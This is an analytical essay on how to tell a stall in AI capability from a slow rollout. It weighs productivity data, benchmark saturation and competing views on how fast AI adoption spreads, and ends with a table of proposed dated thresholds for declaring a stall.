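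Large firms are using AI more without yet reporting more benefit. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40 percent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

### Output per worker

Yotzov and colleagues found a similar gap between use and effect. Nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

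An effect that small, less than half a percentage point a year, would be very hard to see in national statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics recently revised its estimate of annualised growth for a single quarter by more than that, from 1.4 to 2.1 percent.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the increase in output per hour over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) uses a larger figure because it states one quarter's growth as an annual rate. Productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. The improvement is hard to credit to AI, because the faster period began three years before ChatGPT and the latest year was no better than the average since 2019.

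If AI eventually produces a productivity surge like that of the 1920s, the gains should appear in many industries at once. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries after 1919. A rise confined to software companies would be much weaker evidence that AI is changing the whole economy.

### Three ways to misread the evidence

A test that has become too easy can look like a capability stall. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, for example, is about 94 percent, so it can rise by only about 6 more points, however much models improve. Near the top of the scale, the failure rate is a better measure of progress. It fell by about two thirds on that test between the end of 2025 and April 2026, from 19.1 to 6 percent.

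METR's time horizons have a similar problem, because measuring them requires tasks long enough for the best models to fail. METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50 percent success rate, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the published figures now stay near 16 hours, the likely cause is a shortage of longer tasks. Until METR has more of them, nobody can tell from the time horizon whether progress has continued or stopped.

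Test scores can also rise without AI doing much more useful work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite GPT-4, which reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of people taking the bar exam. They argue that this is very little evidence of whether it can practise law, because the exam rewards remembering and applying legal knowledge, which language models do well. Lawyers also have to find out what a client needs and decide what to do, and those skills are much harder to test.

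Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. With a 180 percent increase in activity, each release took more than twice as much coding as it did without AI.

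The extra code may be waiting for people to review and test it, or it may have little value. Some may also go into internal tools that firms never release. The finding fits a slow rollout if firms later remove the bottleneck, and a deployment stall if they can't.

A deliberate pause can look like either kind of stall. If developers stop training new models, the best test scores level off. If they finish a model but hold it back for safety reasons, customers' use may level off. The pauses of 2026 were too short to matter much here. At 15 ECI points a year, Anthropic's six-week delay would set the best score back by less than 2 points, even if no other company released anything better in the meantime.

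A longer pause would be harder to interpret. Developers' announcements help, but a company whose research had stalled would also have a motive to call it a safety pause. Developers that had not paused would provide better evidence. If their models had also stopped improving, the cause would probably be technical.

### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

The slower people expect AI to spread, the longer they should wait before calling a slow rollout a stall. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the spread to take decades. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products across the economy as separate processes. A laboratory can improve a method in months, but a hospital still has to redesign its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. People and institutions take time to make these changes, and caution slows them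 further where errors are dangerous.

They assume that AI will spread like earlier technologies unless specific evidence suggests otherwise, and they don't accept that generative AI has spread unusually fast. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues partly supports them. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but use averaged only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Counting users makes adoption look much more advanced than counting hours does.

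Scott Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that sufficiently capable AI could manage its own adoption. A company that bought computers in the 1980s needed technicians, security specialists and custom software, and might not have wanted to hire all those people. An AI able to do most office jobs could do that work itself. It could start connecting itself to the company's systems the day after the contract was signed, and write the staff training plan.

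Regulation could still slow this down, but many jobs need no government approval, and Alexander expects success in those jobs to persuade regulators in other fields. He estimates that regulation has delayed even Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years.

The history of electrification supports part of each argument. Factory owners were slow to electrify mainly because it didn't pay to replace buildings that still worked, and better advice about electric motors would not have changed that. Much of what firms have to change to use AI is software and office routine, which cost less to replace than a factory and which AI can help rewrite. Alexander's argument is therefore strong for an insurer's back office but much weaker for hospitals and courts, where somebody has to accept legal responsibility.

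His argument also depends on AI that doesn't exist yet. The Sunday figures suggest that most current systems still need employees to direct them, so they can't do much to organise their own adoption. The delay between a new capability and its wide use should get shorter as models improve if Alexander is right, but should stay long even with excellent models if Narayanan and Kapoor are.

### Proposed thresholds for a stall

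People can always explain a disappointing year afterwards, so it helps to decide in advance what would count as a stall. The thresholds below are proposals based on judgement and the readings above, and no organisation has adopted them.

| Proposal | It would count as a sign of | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | Capability stall | The best ECI score is below 177 (it was 167 in September 2026) | 30 September 2028 |
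| Proposal 2 | Capability stall | On at least three tests released in 2027 with best initial scores below 10%, no system has passed 25% | 30 June 2029 |
| Proposal 3 | Deployment stall | The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew by less than 20% in 2028 | 30 April 2029 |
| Proposal 4 | Deployment stall | The four largest builders of data centres together cut capital spending in both 2027 and 2028 | 28 February 2029 |
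| Proposal 5 | Deployment stall | The Census Bureau's twelve-week average is below 29% of firms | 31 October 2028 |
| Proposal 6 | Fizzle | US output per hour has grown by 1.5% a year or less since the end of 2026 | 31 December 2036 |

Proposal 1 allows for a considerable slowdown. If the recent trend continued, the best score would be 195 to 199 by September 2028, so a score below 177 would mean progress had fallen to less than a third of its recent pace. The disappointment over GPT-5 would not have come close to meeting this test, because the best score kept rising at its usual pace afterwards. Proposal 2 checks the index itself, in case it stops working well as its older tests saturate.

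To count as a deployment stall, a slowdown should meet Proposal 5 and either Proposal 3 or 4 while AI capabilities are still improving. Investment alone is too unreliable a sign. A rule based only on investment would have given an early warning about nuclear power, but also a false alarm about the internet, because telecommunications companies cut their investment for several years after 2000 while internet use kept growing.

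Proposal 5 would be met if adoption rose by only about 2 points a year, compared with 6 to 10 points in 2026. If the Census Bureau changes its question again, the count should restart from the first twelve weeks under the new wording, with the same limit.

If governments or the leading developers suspend training, the dates for the first five proposals should be postponed by the length of the suspension, up to five years. A longer suspension would itself be a reason to expect the kind of politically caused fizzle that Aaronson and Barak describe.

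Proposal 6 has a much later date because productivity responds last. The end of 2036 is 14 years after the release of ChatGPT, as long as the gap between IBM's first personal computer and the productivity revival of 1995. If factory electrification is the better guide, 2036 would be about twenty years too early.
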